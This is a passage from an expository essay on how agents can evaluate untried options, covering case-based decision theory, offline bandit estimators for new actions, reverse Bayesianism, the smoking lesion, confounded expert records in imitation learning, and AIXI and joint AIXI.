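These scores are not expected utilities, and both EDT and CDT need an outcome model. A variant of the theory comes closer to providing one by dividing each similarity by the total for that act, so that the weights add up to 1. The combined weight of the cases in which a led to outcome x then works like P(x|a). But if we apply the same step to similar acts, the only relevant memory for the new house gets a weight of 1, and the house is worth 4 instead of 2 even though the two houses are only half alike. The original sum treats the new house as equally likely to be as good as the old one or to just meet her aspirations. This is more cautious, but it makes the prediction depend on her aspirations.

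Gilboa, Minardi and Samuelson (2020), in *Theories and Cases in Decisions under Uncertainty*, obtain probabilities by combining cases with general theories. The support for outcome x if the agent takes a is

W(x|a) = S(x, a) + Σ P(t) · P_t(x|a), summed over every theory t.

Here S(x, a) is the total similarity of the present problem to the past problems in which the agent took a and got x, P(t) is the agent's confidence in theory t, and P_t(x|a) is the probability of x under t. Dividing each outcome's support by the total support gives its probability. Suppose the agent has equal confidence in two theories, which give an act success probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If it has never taken the act, it has no past cases to add support, and the probability of success is 0.5. If it remembers successes with a total similarity of 3 and no failures, the probability is (3 + 0.5)/(3 + 1) = 0.875.

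Cases are most useful when all the theories have failed. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the New York Stock Exchange closed for several days. The day before it reopened, a market analyst forecast a fall of 7 per cent, based on what had happened after earlier attacks such as Pearl Harbor, and he was nearly right. Gilboa and colleagues suggest that he had put aside theories that gave such an attack almost no probability. By contrast, an agent considering an untried act has no cases to use, because only cases of that same act count, so it has to rely on theories alone.

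In this model, the theories predict what an act would lead to but not which act the agent will take. Gilboa and colleagues say that including the agent's own choice would create a circularity. Leaving it out keeps the model simple, but the model then cannot represent the climber's situation, in which her temperament affects both whether she attempts the rock face and whether she succeeds.

### Learning from a log of past choices

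Online services have to choose among new options every day because new articles and videos keep arriving. A service typically has a log produced by its old *policy*, a rule that maps each situation to an option or to probabilities over options. Each entry consists of a context c (such as facts about the viewer), the option a that the policy chose and the reward r. The service wants to train a better policy from this log without experimenting on its users. *Offline Contextual Bandits in the Presence of New Actions* (Kishimoto, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) studies how to do this when some options do not appear in the log.

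The usual methods require *full support*, meaning that the old policy had a positive probability of choosing every option in every context. One such method, importance weighting, multiplies each logged reward by the new policy's probability of choosing that option, divided by the old policy's, and averages the results. Suppose a video service's old policy showed thumbnail A to 80 per cent of viewers and thumbnail B to 20 per cent, and B earned a reward of 4 each time. A new policy would show B half the time and a new thumbnail, C, the other half. Each logged showing of B gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, so B contributes 0.2 × 2.5 × 4 = 2. C contributes nothing, because no viewer has seen it. The estimated value is therefore 2 for the mixed policy and 4 for a policy that always shows B. If C would earn 10 each time, the mixed policy is actually worth 7.

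Importance weighting thus values an untried option at zero, as case-based theory does. In case-based theory zero is the aspiration level, but rewards in this setting are never negative, so zero is the worst possible value. An algorithm that adjusts the policy to raise the estimate will move probability away from C.

*Doubly robust* estimation adds a model of the reward, q̂(c, a). It averages the model's predictions over the options that the new policy would choose, then uses the logged rewards to correct the model's errors. The model makes a prediction for C, but if thumbnails are identified only by name, the logged data provide no basis for that prediction, and no logged reward can correct it. In the experiments of Kishimoto and colleagues, policies trained with importance weighting or doubly robust estimation never chose a new option.

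A new option is harder to evaluate than one that the old policy avoided only in some contexts. If the service never showed thumbnail A to children, it can still learn something about A from adults' responses.

### Features in place of trials

Kishimoto and colleagues get round the missing data by describing each option by its features. A thumbnail might have a title at the top or the bottom, in large or small type. A new thumbnail may then be a new combination of familiar features. Suppose the log contains these average rewards for one kind of viewer:

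| | Large title | Small title |
|---|---|---|
| Title at the top | 5 | 3 |
| Title at the bottom | never shown | 4 |

At the top, a large title earned 2 more than a small one. If size makes the same difference at the bottom, the new thumbnail will earn 4 + 2 = 6, which would make it the best of the four. This prediction uses the *linearity* assumption. The expected reward q(c, a) is a sum of separate contributions, one from each feature:

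q(c, a) = q₁(c, f₁) + q₂(c, f₂) + … + q_d(c, f_d),

where f₁ to f_d are the features of option a.

The PseudoInverse estimator, an existing method, relies on linearity and replaces full support with *independent support*, which means the old policy must have had a positive probability of showing each feature value in every context, but not each combination. Kishimoto and colleagues say that the estimate is then correct on average, but the log must also contain enough overlapping combinations to separate the features' effects, as the three thumbnails in the table do. Suppose the log contains only the large title at the top, which earned 5, and the small title at the bottom, which earned 4. Every feature value appears, but size and position change together, so their effects cannot be separated. A small title at the top might earn 5, if only position matters, or 4, if only size does. The method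 uses the smallest feature effects that fit the log, so it predicts 4.5 in either case.

Linearity is also a strong assumption. A large title at the bottom might cover the actors' faces and earn only 1, and nothing in the table could reveal this. Kishimoto and colleagues therefore allow a chosen group of features to interact. Their *local linearity* assumption adds a term for the combination of the first s features:

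q(c, a) = q₁(c, f₁) + … + q_d(c, f_d) + q₁:ₛ(c, f₁, …, fₛ).

In return, the old policy must have had a positive probability of showing every combination of those s features, along with each value of the others. If title size and position can interact, the service needs data from viewers who saw a large title at the bottom. It can still predict how a new thumbnail with this title and a picture of a child will perform, as long as the log includes that title with other pictures and that picture with other titles. The more features the service allows to interact, the more combinations it must already have tried. With five features of three values each, letting two interact requires data on all 9 of their combinations. Letting all five interact requires data on all 243 options, which leaves no untried options to predict.

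The resulting estimator, LCPI, represents each option as a list of zeros and ones. With three features of two values each, six entries record which values the option has, and four more record its combination of values for the first two features. LCPI estimates how much each entry contributes to the reward, then adds up the contributions to predict the reward of any option, tried or untried.

### How PONA weighs new options against old ones

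LCPI can mislead the service about familiar options too, because it imposes the same assumption on them even when their own records contradict it. Doubly robust estimation makes no such assumption about familiar options but cannot evaluate new ones. Kishimoto and colleagues combine the two in an algorithm called PONA. At each step of training, it changes the policy in the direction

κ · (LCPI estimate) + (1 − κ) · (doubly robust estimate),

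where κ is a number from 0 to 1. A higher κ makes the policy readier to choose new options and more dependent on local linearity.

The researchers choose κ from 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 by estimating which value gives the best policy on held-out logged data. But these data contain no new options either, so importance weighting again counts every new option as zero, and under doubly robust estimation a new option's value depends entirely on the reward model. The researchers can instead require new options to make up a minimum share of the policy's choices. In their simulations, raising this minimum increased the share of new options and lowered the overall reward. The service therefore still has to decide partly for itself how far to trust the features.

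The simulations used 243 options, each with five features that could take three values. The reward was the sum of separate feature effects, an interaction among the first few features, and an interaction among all five whose strength the researchers varied. The researchers trained policies on logs of 500 to 4,000 choices and averaged the results over 200 runs. With 2,000 or more logged choices, LCPI by itself chose especially well among new options but earned less overall than doubly robust estimation. PONA chose new options and still matched or slightly exceeded the overall reward of doubly robust estimation, whatever percentage of the options was new. LCPI's overall reward gradually fell as the researchers strengthened the five-way interaction, which violates the local linearity assumption. PONA was less affected because the tuning gave more weight to the doubly robust estimate.

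PONA took new options without losing reward, but gained little by taking them. In the simulations, an ordinary regression of reward on features chose among new options about as well as PONA did. The researchers measured the average reward per new option taken, so a policy could score well while hardly ever taking one.

The regression did much worse on real data. KuaiRec, a data set from a video app, covers 1,411 users and 3,327 videos and records how much of almost every video each user watched. The researchers could therefore leave options out of the training log and still check how users had responded to them. They described the videos by tags and three levels of category, which produced 117 options, and ran 50 simulations. PONA again matched doubly robust estimation overall and chose much better among new options than the regression, which, like the PseudoInverse method, did no better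 on them than choosing at random. However, the researchers had selected the existing options so that the log would meet PONA's support condition as far as possible, and a real service's log may not meet it as well.

### What the features must capture

An agent that predicts an untried option's reward from its features assumes that those features include everything that affects the reward. Two thumbnails with the same recorded features can still differ in the actor's expression. The agent also needs experience of each feature value. It can't use data about red and white titles to predict how viewers will respond to a green one, unless it describes colours by a feature that green shares with them, such as brightness.

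Even if the list of features is complete and every value is familiar, the features may not combine as the agent expects. Two sedatives that are each safe alone may be dangerous together, and the records of patients who took only one will not show this. The difficulty is similar to choosing a class for Ramsey's yellow toadstool.

An agent can test its assumption to some extent by hiding combinations it has tried and predicting them from the rest, as the KuaiRec experiment does. Good predictions give it some reason to trust its prediction for a new combination, but less reason if the combination is new because someone expected it to go badly. For example, designers who know that large titles at the bottom cover faces will avoid putting them there, and the log won't include what the designers knew.

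### Outcomes missing from the list

Even an agent with good features can predict only outcomes it has thought of. Steele and Stefansson describe a conservationist who wants to get rid of prickly pear, a cactus that is invading her country. She could release a moth that may eat it, or carry on digging it up by hand. She is 90 per cent confident that the moth will eat the cactus and considers only one other outcome, that it won't. It has not occurred to her that the moth might eat native plants instead. (Australia did release such a moth in the 1920s, and it did eradicate the cactus, but some other introductions of this kind there went badly.)

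If the possibility later occurs to her, ordinary Bayesian updating can't give it a positive probability. Her two original outcomes already share all of the probability, so the new one has to start at 0. No evidence can then raise it, as Romanovskiy (2022) explains in *A-ha, I hadn’t thought of that*.

Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose a rule for such cases. When an agent becomes aware of a new outcome, it shifts probability to that outcome from the old possibilities while keeping the ratios between the old ones the same. Karni and Vierø derive the rule from conditions on the agent's preferences, mainly that becoming aware of something new should not change how the agent ranks acts that differ only in the situations it already knew about. The rule gets its name because ordinary conditioning reverses the step, returning the agent to its old probabilities if it later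 rules out the new possibility.

Suppose the conservationist values eradicating the cactus at 10, a moth that does not eat it at −2, damage to native plants at −50 and digging by hand at 0. Her probabilities change as follows if she gives the new outcome a probability of 10 or 20 per cent.

| Result of releasing the moth | Utility | Before | New outcome at 10% | New outcome at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
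| It eats the cactus | 10 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| It does not eat the cactus | −2 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| It eats native plants instead | −50 | not considered | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Expected utility | | 8.8 | 2.92 | −2.96 |

The ratio between the first two outcomes is nine to one throughout, but her choice also depends on the probability of the new outcome, which the rule does not determine. She should release the moth if that probability is below about 15 per cent and keep digging if it is higher. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) quotes a passage in which Karni and Vierø acknowledge this limit.

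The rule constrains the agent even less when she discovers a new option. In Karni and Vierø's framework, a state assigns a consequence to every act, so a new act splits each old state into several. Suppose the walker is 90 per cent confident that a familiar berry from a certain valley is harmless, and then finds the hybrid growing beside it. The state in which the familiar berry is harmless splits into one in which the hybrid is harmless too and one in which it isn't. The rule requires only that these two probabilities add up to 0.9, so she could be certain that the hybrid is harmless or certain that it is poisonous.

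Chakravarty and colleagues fill the gap by assuming that the results of different acts are statistically independent and that the agent somehow learns the probability of each result of the new act. If the hybrid is harmless with probability 0.7, both berries are harmless with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. They think independence is reasonable for some pairs of acts. For example, whether fracking contaminates groundwater probably has nothing to do with whether imported liquefied gas catches fire. Independence is not reasonable for the risks of catching HIV from shared needles and from unprotected sex, since both depend on how common the virus is.

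Independence rules out the kind of inference this section began with, because the familiar berry could then teach the walker nothing about the hybrid. Chakravarty and colleagues also give a formula for acts whose results are correlated. If the familiar berry is harmless with probability p, the hybrid is harmless with probability δ and the correlation between the two is ρ, then

P(both harmless) = δp + ρ · √(δ(1 − δ)p(1 − p)).

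Suppose contaminated soil would spoil both berries, and the correlation between them is 0.3. The probability that both are harmless rises to about 0.67. If she eats the familiar berry and feels fine, her probability that the hybrid is harmless rises from 0.7 to about 0.75. If she falls ill, it drops to about 0.29. The correlation plays the same role here as act similarity did for the house buyer, and she has to estimate it from something other than trials of the hybrid.

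### When the old ratios should change

Keeping the old ratios can also be a mistake. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson argue against it as a general rule. They defend a more restricted principle instead, according to Stockholm University's notice of a seminar on the paper.

One problem is that a new possibility can change the significance of evidence the agent already has. Suppose the conservationist at first thought it equally likely that wild moths would or would not eat the cactus. She then watched caged moths eat it, which she thought had a probability of 0.9 if wild moths would eat it and 0.1 if they wouldn't. Her odds that wild moths would eat the cactus therefore became nine to one. Later, it occurs to her for the first time that starving moths may eat anything, so she raises the second probability from 0.1 to 0.5. Her odds should fall to nine to five,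 although she has observed nothing new.

The rule can also give conflicting results, depending on how the agent describes the possibilities. The walker thinks a shrub is a blueberry with probability 0.7 and a poisonous tutsan with probability 0.3. She then remembers deadly nightshade and gives it 0.1. If she keeps the ratio of blueberry to tutsan at seven to three, the probability of blueberry falls to 0.63. But before she thought of nightshade, "poisonous" also had probability 0.3. If she instead keeps the ratio of blueberry to poisonous at seven to three, blueberry stays at 0.7 and only tutsan loses probability.

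Anna Mahtani has published counterexamples to the rule. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds by dividing the change into two stages. The agent first revises its set of possibilities, then extends its probabilities to the new set. In the first stage, the walker would have to settle whether nightshade is a new kind of plant that competes with both old kinds or a new way for the shrub to be poisonous. She could then apply the ratio rule to the right descriptions, but the rule couldn't help her choose them.

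A discovery may also show that something the agent thought possible is not. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalised the original result to allow for this. Romanovskiy concludes that the rule of keeping the old ratios has exceptions, but can still be part of a systematic procedure for changing one's beliefs. This seems reasonable. If the conservationist has no reason to think that the danger to native plants affects how likely the moth is to eat the cactus rather than ignore it, she has no reason to change that ratio.

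The conservationist could also allow for surprises without having a particular one in mind. Karni and Vierø (2016) model an agent that assigns a probability to discovering an unknown consequence and a utility to consequences it cannot yet describe. Romanovskiy argues against giving "none of the above" a definite probability, and denies that an agent must always include such an entry. But she may have some evidence about surprises in general. If 4 out of 20 comparable introductions of foreign species caused harm that nobody had foreseen, she has a reason to assign a probability of about 20 per cent to such harm here. She would still have to decide which introductions were comparable and how bad the next surprise might be, because she should keep digging if its utility is −50 but release the moth if it is −5.

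## Learning from the records of other agents

Other people made the decisions behind all 20 of the conservationist's comparable introductions. The people in such a record chose for their own reasons and on their own information, and an agent who has never taken the option may differ from them in ways that affect the result. The group the agent compares itself with is its *reference class*, and the *reference-class problem* is how to choose that group.

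Suppose the walker asks in a village about a berry she has never tried, and learns that 100 people have eaten it and 10 of them fell ill. The 80 who could tell ripe fruit from unripe all stayed well, so the 10 who fell ill were among the 20 who couldn't. The walker can't tell either, so her risk is closer to 50 per cent than to 10. She could go on to ask how many of those 20 were her age or shared her allergies, but the group shrinks with every question, and she may end up relying on two people or on nobody. She might also never have thought to ask about ripeness, since records usually list what people did and what happened to them, but not what they knew.

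### The smoking lesion

The *smoking lesion* is a puzzle based on Fisher's hypothesis that a gene causes both smoking and cancer. (Some versions have a brain lesion instead of a gene.) A woman who has never smoked accepts the hypothesis and is thinking of starting. Smoking would be worth 1 to her and cancer −10. She has this record of 1,000 other people:

| | Carriers of the gene | Everyone else | Total |
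|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 180 | 160 | 340 |
| Smokers who got cancer | 90 | 8 | 98 |
| Non-smokers | 20 | 640 | 660 |
| Non-smokers who got cancer | 10 | 32 | 42 |

Half of the carriers got cancer, and so did 5 per cent of everyone else, whether they smoked or not. But 29 per cent of smokers got it and only 6 per cent of non-smokers, because most smokers were carriers. If she treats herself as a typical member of whichever group she joins, then

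V(smoke) = 1 − 10 × 98/340 = −1.88

V(abstain) = −10 × 42/660 = −0.64

and EDT recommends abstaining. Under CDT, her probability of being a carrier is 0.2 whatever she does, so her probability of cancer is (0.2 × 0.5) + (0.8 × 0.05) = 0.14 either way. Smoking is then worth −0.4 and abstaining −1.4. Almost everyone thinks that abstaining would be a mistake here, as Schwarz notes in a blog post on Ahmed's work, *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*.

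### The tickle defence

Ahmed and other evidentialists reply that she has chosen the wrong reference class. Their argument is the tickle defence, which also applied to the climber who noticed a thrill:

1. The gene makes people smoke by giving them a craving, and in no other way.
2. The woman can tell whether she has the craving.
3. So she already has the evidence that her craving, or lack of one, provides about the gene.
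4. Among people who have the craving, smokers are no more likely than non-smokers to be carriers. The same is true among people who don't have it.
5. Smoking would therefore tell her nothing more about her risk of cancer, and EDT recommends it because she would enjoy it.

Suppose that all 200 carriers have the craving, along with 100 of the other 800 people. Ninety per cent of those with the craving smoke, as do 10 per cent of those without it, which gives the totals in the table. If she has the craving, her probability of being a carrier is two-thirds whether she smokes or not. Her probability of cancer is then 0.35 either way, so smoking is worth −2.5 and abstaining −3.5. If she doesn't have the craving, her probability of cancer is 0.05 either way, so smoking is worth 0.5 and abstaining −0.5.

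The comparison now rests on less data, since only 30 people in the record had the craving and abstained. It also requires a record of who had the craving. Without one, she knows she has the craving but can't look up the other people who had it.

Critics have questioned both the first and second steps. Bas van Fraassen suggested that the gene might affect whether people who intend to smoke do so. Ahmed answers that the woman's real option is then to *try* to smoke, and trying is not evidence of the gene. Schwarz accepts this answer but has a stronger objection to the second step. He argues that decision theory tells an agent to choose the act that is best by its actual beliefs and desires, and an agent could always do this without knowing what they are.

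Schwarz describes a version of the case in which the gene causes a desire to smoke so strong that carriers would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither, while everyone else has at most a weak desire. The woman is not a carrier but doesn't know this, and she can't identify her own desires by introspection. If all carriers smoke and all non-carriers follow EDT and abstain, smoking would make her certain that she is a carrier. With the earlier utilities, smoking is worth 1 − 5 = −4 and abstaining is worth −0.5, so she abstains and gives up a harmless pleasure. Schwarz is not fully convinced that the case is coherent, but he thinks that if it is, it is a problem for EDT even if it is unrealistic.

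One response is that an agent will discover her desires by deliberating. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, sets out the version that Eells and Jeffrey developed. In this version, a common cause can lead a rational agent to an act only through her beliefs and desires. She learns what these are as she reflects on which act looks best, and the act itself then provides no further evidence of the common cause. What she learns about her own attitudes is called a *metatickle*.

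Brian Skyrms showed that this may not happen in time. Suppose an agent facing Newcomb's problem is undecided, and thinks the million is 90 per cent likely if she takes one box and 10 per cent if she takes both. EDT favours one box, so she becomes more confident that she will take it. As she does, the gap between the two probabilities shrinks, but EDT favours one box until the gap reaches 0.001, where the extra $1,000 from taking both boxes exactly offsets it. She stops there, almost certain to take one box, and never reaches the point where the two theories agree.

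Huttegger replies with models of deliberation that drop one of Skyrms's assumptions and make EDT agree with CDT. He thinks the two still conflict when an agent expects to be less than fully effective. So the defence is convincing for a person who can feel the craving, but it depends on a good deal of self-knowledge.

### An expert who can see the answer

The woman may know more about herself than the record shows about other people. A record can also mislead because the people in it knew more than the agent does. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives a minimal example. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and a fair coin decides which. Let X be the number of the box with the prize and A the number of the box that the player opens. The player succeeds (U = 1) only if A = X.

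An expert who can see X always opens the right box, so the record shows a success rate of 1 for both boxes. An agent who cannot see X and bases its outcome model on this record will expect to win whichever box it opens, but it will win only half the time.

To find the mistake, write the expert's joint distribution as

P(X, A, U) = P(X) · P(A|X) · P(U|A, X).

Dividing by P(A) gives

P(X, U|A) = P(X|A) · P(U|A, X).

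For the expert, P(X|A) is 1 when X = A, because the expert's choice reveals where the prize is. Now let P′ be the distribution for the agent who cannot see X. The coin is the same, so P′(X) = P(X). The boxes work in the same way, so P′(U|A, X) = P(U|A, X). But the agent's choice is independent of X, so P′(A|X) = P′(A). Its joint distribution is therefore P(X) · P′(A) · P(U|A, X), and dividing by P′(A) gives

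P′(X, U|A) = P(X) · P(U|A, X).

The only change is that P(X) replaces P(X|A). If the agent opens box 1, its probability of success is (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 0) = 0.5, and it is also 0.5 for box 2.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl's *do-operator* gives the same result. P(x|do(a)) is the probability of x when someone sets A to a from outside, so that the usual causes of A have no influence on it. To calculate it, one draws a graph with an arrow from each variable to whatever it directly affects. Here X affects A, and both affect U. One then deletes every arrow into A, which removes the factor P(A|X) from the joint distribution, sets A to a and leaves the other factors alone:

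P(X, U|do(a)) = P(X) · P(U|a, X).

This equals P′(X, U|a), because deleting the arrow from X to A makes the act independent of X, as does replacing the expert with an agent who can't see X. X is a *confounder* in the expert's record, a common cause of the act and the outcome that creates a misleading association between them.

### Combinations that the expert never tried

The corrected formula needs P(U|A, X) for all four combinations of A and X, but the expert's record covers only the two in which A = X. The other two have probability zero in the record, so the record fails the support condition for importance weighting. The zero in the calculation above came from the rules of the game.

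Few records come with such rules. Suppose two infections are equally common and have the same symptoms. A specialist with a laboratory test always prescribes the matching drug, and every patient recovers. A ship's doctor who has both drugs but no test wants to use this record. Let recovery be worth 1 and waiting for the next port 0.2. If the wrong drug has no effect and is worth 0, prescribing either drug is worth 0.5 on average, so the doctor should prescribe one. If the wrong drug causes harm worth −3, prescribing either is worth −1 on average, so the doctor should wait. The specialist never prescribes the wrong drug, so the record doesn't show which case the doctor is in.

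CDT needs the missing value as much as EDT does. A causal decision theorist would treat each infection as part of a causal hypothesis K and need U(K & a) for the drug that doesn't match the infection. The causal graph shows that the result depends on both the drug and the infection, but not how. Both drugs have long records, but giving the wrong one is an untried option, so the agent has to predict its result from chemistry, animal tests or a similar mistake elsewhere.

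### Does the correction require causal knowledge?

Ortega and colleagues conclude that the agent must know the causal structure, because the same record could have come from a game in which the arrow between X and A ran the other way. For example, a host might wait for the player to open a box and then slip the prize into it. The record would again show a success rate of 1 for each box, but in this game P(U = 1|do(a)) is also 1, and an agent who can't see anything would win every time. No amount of data about boxes and prizes alone would be enough to distinguish the two games.

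Vassend makes a similar point about the smoking gene. He calls EDT naive if it uses correlations uncritically, and sophisticated if it first conditions on whatever confounds them, such as the gene or the craving. A causalist would see sophisticated EDT as a way of imitating CDT. Vassend also argues that it fails to match CDT in some ordinary cases, unrelated to Newcomb's problem, where the best act won't influence the desired outcome.

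An evidentialist can answer that P′ can be derived without mentioning causes, from the probability of each prize location, an outcome model and the assumption that the agent's choice is independent of X. That assumption is false in the game with the helpful host, so an evidentialist would not make it there and would also expect to win. The agent could also learn the right answer without a graph, from a record of players who couldn't see X. Those players won half the time in the first game and always in the second. On this reading, EDT does not recommend trusting the expert's record, because an agent who knows that it can't see X should not put itself in the same reference class as someone who can.

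The evidentialist is right about the calculation, although in practice people often know that two things are independent because they know how each came about. The example gives no reason to prefer either theory, because both give 0.5. They would differ only if the agent's choice were evidence about X without affecting it, as in Newcomb's problem. How the expert's record misleads people has no bearing on which theory is right in that case.

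### Programs that imitate experts

Computer scientists often build an agent by training a program to predict what an expert would do and then letting it act on its predictions. This creates a second problem, because the program's later predictions are based partly on its own earlier acts. Ortega and colleagues found that the program can treat those acts as if they were the expert's and use them as evidence about the world.

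They illustrate this with a slot machine that has five arms. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it 60 per cent of the time, and each of the others 10 per cent of the time. Suppose the program, which lacks this information, starts by pulling arm 3 and wins nothing. If it treats the pull as the expert's, its probability that arm 3 is best rises from 0.2 to 0.6, then falls to 0.33 after the loss, which is still higher than before the pull. If it treats the pull as an intervention, it updates only on the loss, and the probability falls to 0.08. In three runs of 20 pulls, programs that treated their pulls as the expert's kept repeating earlier choices, and two of the three settled on a wrong arm. All three programs that treated their pulls as interventions ended up mostly pulling the best arm.

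The proposed remedy was to let the program act during training and have an expert say what the right act would have been. This requires the expert to be available during training. Recorded demonstrations, however many, are not enough in general without assumptions about what the expert could see.

In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) instead tried training the program on the results of its own acts. Their padlock has 15 switches. The correct settings of the first ten never change, but those of the last five are new in every game, and only the experts know them. A program trained on the experts' games learns to expect the lock to open once the last switches are set, even when it has set them itself without knowing the correct settings. After further training on its own games, including the failures, the error in its predictions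 of success fell from 1.39 to 0.18 on the researchers' scale. But the share of games in which it opened the lock rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent, because the training could not supply the last five settings for a new game.

The same researchers found that a program can also use the wrong reference class for its own future acts. In their card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and everything else loses. The program learns from players who choose at random, and then picks each card with the probability that a winning player would have picked it. Only a quarter of the random players who started with a diamond went on to win, so the program starts with a diamond just a third of the time. Yet after a diamond it would always choose two more and win. Retraining it on its own winning games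 gradually corrects this:

| | Probability of starting with a diamond | Probability of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Program before retraining | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| After one round | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| After two rounds | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| After three rounds | 4/5 | 9/10 |

In *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, Karwowski and Douglas (2025) prove that retraining of this kind never lowers the expected reward, and that it converges on the best policy if the original players had some probability of taking every act in every situation. If no player had ever started with a diamond, the program would give that option a probability of zero before retraining and after every round, even though it was the best. In tests on 140 small, randomly generated decision problems, rewards rose almost in step with how well the program's choices fitted its own later behaviour. Karwowski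 and Douglas have not yet tested this on larger models.

*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) returns to the harder task of learning from demonstrations alone. It considers a program that learns to price airline tickets from experts' past prices. The experts know about holidays and events that are missing from the data. Prices also move with operating costs that the experts don't know when they set their profit margins. The program should infer the influence of holidays and events from the price history, but not copy the effect of operating costs as if it were part of the experts' strategy.

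Their method assumes that the unknown costs add to the price the experts intended, and that costs far enough apart in time are unrelated. Older history then helps predict the present situation but not the present costs, so the program can use it to separate the two. The method outperformed earlier ones in simulated tasks. At best, however, it can only average over what the experts might have seen, given the history. With the two boxes there is no history, so the agent would still win half the time.

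Language models, which generate text by predicting it one piece at a time, face the same difficulty when they read their own words. Douglas and colleagues imagine a model that guesses that Maxwell wrote a paper, then takes the guess as evidence that he did. To avoid this, a model has to distinguish its own words from other people's. G. and Lindsey (2026) found in *From Simulation to Enaction* that models can do this after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Each of the five models they compared predicted the next piece of text more confidently when reading its own answers than when reading another model's. A model without this later training showed almost no difference. In one family of models, the ability appeared after training on example answers that the model had not written, so it did not depend on practice with the model's own output.

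It is less clear whether models use this ability to discount their own guesses. G. and Lindsey measured how confident the models were, but not whether that confidence was justified. A model that mistook its own guess for evidence would also become more confident after making it.

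## Agents that model their own actions and the world together

A program that predicts its own words the same way it predicts other people's has a joint distribution over acts and outcomes, so it assigns probabilities to its own acts, including ones it has never taken. The most general theory of such agents grew out of AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 as an ideal learner for any environment a computer could simulate.

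### A number for every act

AIXI's hypotheses are programs that take the agent's acts as input and give probabilities for what the agent will observe next, including a reward between 0 and 1. AIXI starts from a *universal prior*, which gives every hypothesis a positive weight and favours simple ones. If the shortest program for a hypothesis is n bits long, its weight is about 1/2ⁿ. After each observation, AIXI multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave that observation, then rescales the weights. It then follows the plan with the highest expected reward, averaged over all the hypotheses by weight. No real computer could do this, since there are infinitely many programs and some run forever without producing an output.

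Suppose AIXI has pulled the left of two levers a hundred times, receiving a reward of 1 each time, and has never pulled the right one. Suppose also, for simplicity, that only two programs fit this record. In a 10-bit program both levers give a reward of 1, and in a 12-bit program only the left one does. The programs have weights of 1/1,024 and 1/4,096, so AIXI assigns a probability of 0.8 to the right lever giving a reward. The full mixture contains infinitely many programs that fit the record, but the method is the same. It always produces a number, because every finite history is generated by some program, if only one that lists it outright, and therefore has a positive probability.

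AIXI assigns no probability to its own acts. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, define an environment as a function that takes acts and returns probabilities of observations, and point out that it is "not a joint probability distribution over actions and percepts". AIXI therefore never has to divide by the probability that it will take a given act.

AIXI has to treat itself as standing outside the world. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to a video game player who presses buttons and watches the screen but doesn't think the game is simulating her. AIXI has no hypothesis in which the rules that produce its observations also produce its actions.

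### When the mixture predicts the act too

Wyeth and Hutter's *joint AIXI* removes this separation in the most direct way. Its programs predict the whole sequence of acts and observations, and to find out what would follow act a, it conditions on a. The weight of program i becomes

wᵢ(h, a) = wᵢ · νᵢ(h, a) / Σ wⱼ · νⱼ(h, a), summed over every program j,

where h is the history so far, wᵢ is the program's prior weight and νᵢ(h, a) is the probability it gives to that history followed by a. A program therefore gains weight if it predicted the act well, whether or not the act has any effect on what the program describes.

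Suppose the two lever programs have weights of 0.8 and 0.2 after the hundred pulls. The first assigns probability 0.01 to the agent pulling the right lever next, and the second assigns 0.1. Joint AIXI's probability of a reward if it pulls the right lever is then (0.8 × 0.01)/(0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.1), or about 0.29, while AIXI's would stay at 0.8. Wyeth and Hutter therefore describe joint AIXI as a kind of evidential decision theory. The climber's attempt was also evidence of recklessness, but she needed a theory of temperament to get her act probabilities, whereas joint AIXI's programs supply them.

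Wyeth and Hutter also describe an intermediate mixture, which keeps the joint programs but adjusts their weights only according to how well they predicted the observations. It would give 0.8 for the right lever. They find it intriguing because it seems to give some weight to both CDT and EDT while evaluating hypotheses by CDT's standards.

### A world that repeats the act

The simplest environment in their paper takes a 0 or a 1 from the agent and returns the same digit as the reward. This is easy for AIXI because one of the programs in its mixture predicts the reward by copying the action, and is never wrong. The probability the mixture gives to the whole sequence of rewards therefore can't fall below that program's prior weight.

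Joint AIXI has no such guarantee, because its programs must also predict the acts. A program that treats the acts as coin tosses and copies them perfectly still loses half its probability with every act. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some infinite sequence of acts, the probability that joint AIXI's mixture assigns to the correct rewards shrinks to zero. The proof adapts a 2011 theorem about predicting some digits of a sequence when an adversary picks the others.

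The probability missing from the first theorem goes to the possibility that the history ends, so joint AIXI does not come to expect the wrong reward. Some programs stop producing output, so the mixture always leaves some probability that nothing more will happen. *Normalisation* removes this by rescaling the probabilities of the possible next digits so that they add up to 1. Wyeth and Hutter show that the normalised mixture eventually predicts any deterministic environment correctly, however the agent chooses its acts. That includes the copying environment, so the missing probability cannot be going to the wrong digit. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that their positive result extends to environments with an element of chance, but the question is open.

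The failure theorem also assumes that an adversary chooses the acts. Wyeth and Hutter considered this worst case because joint AIXI's choices are too hard to compute for any of its own programs to describe, which makes it hard to guarantee anything about them. A working joint AIXI would choose its own acts and might never produce the sequence that causes the failure. No one knows whether it would learn to behave well in ordinary environments.

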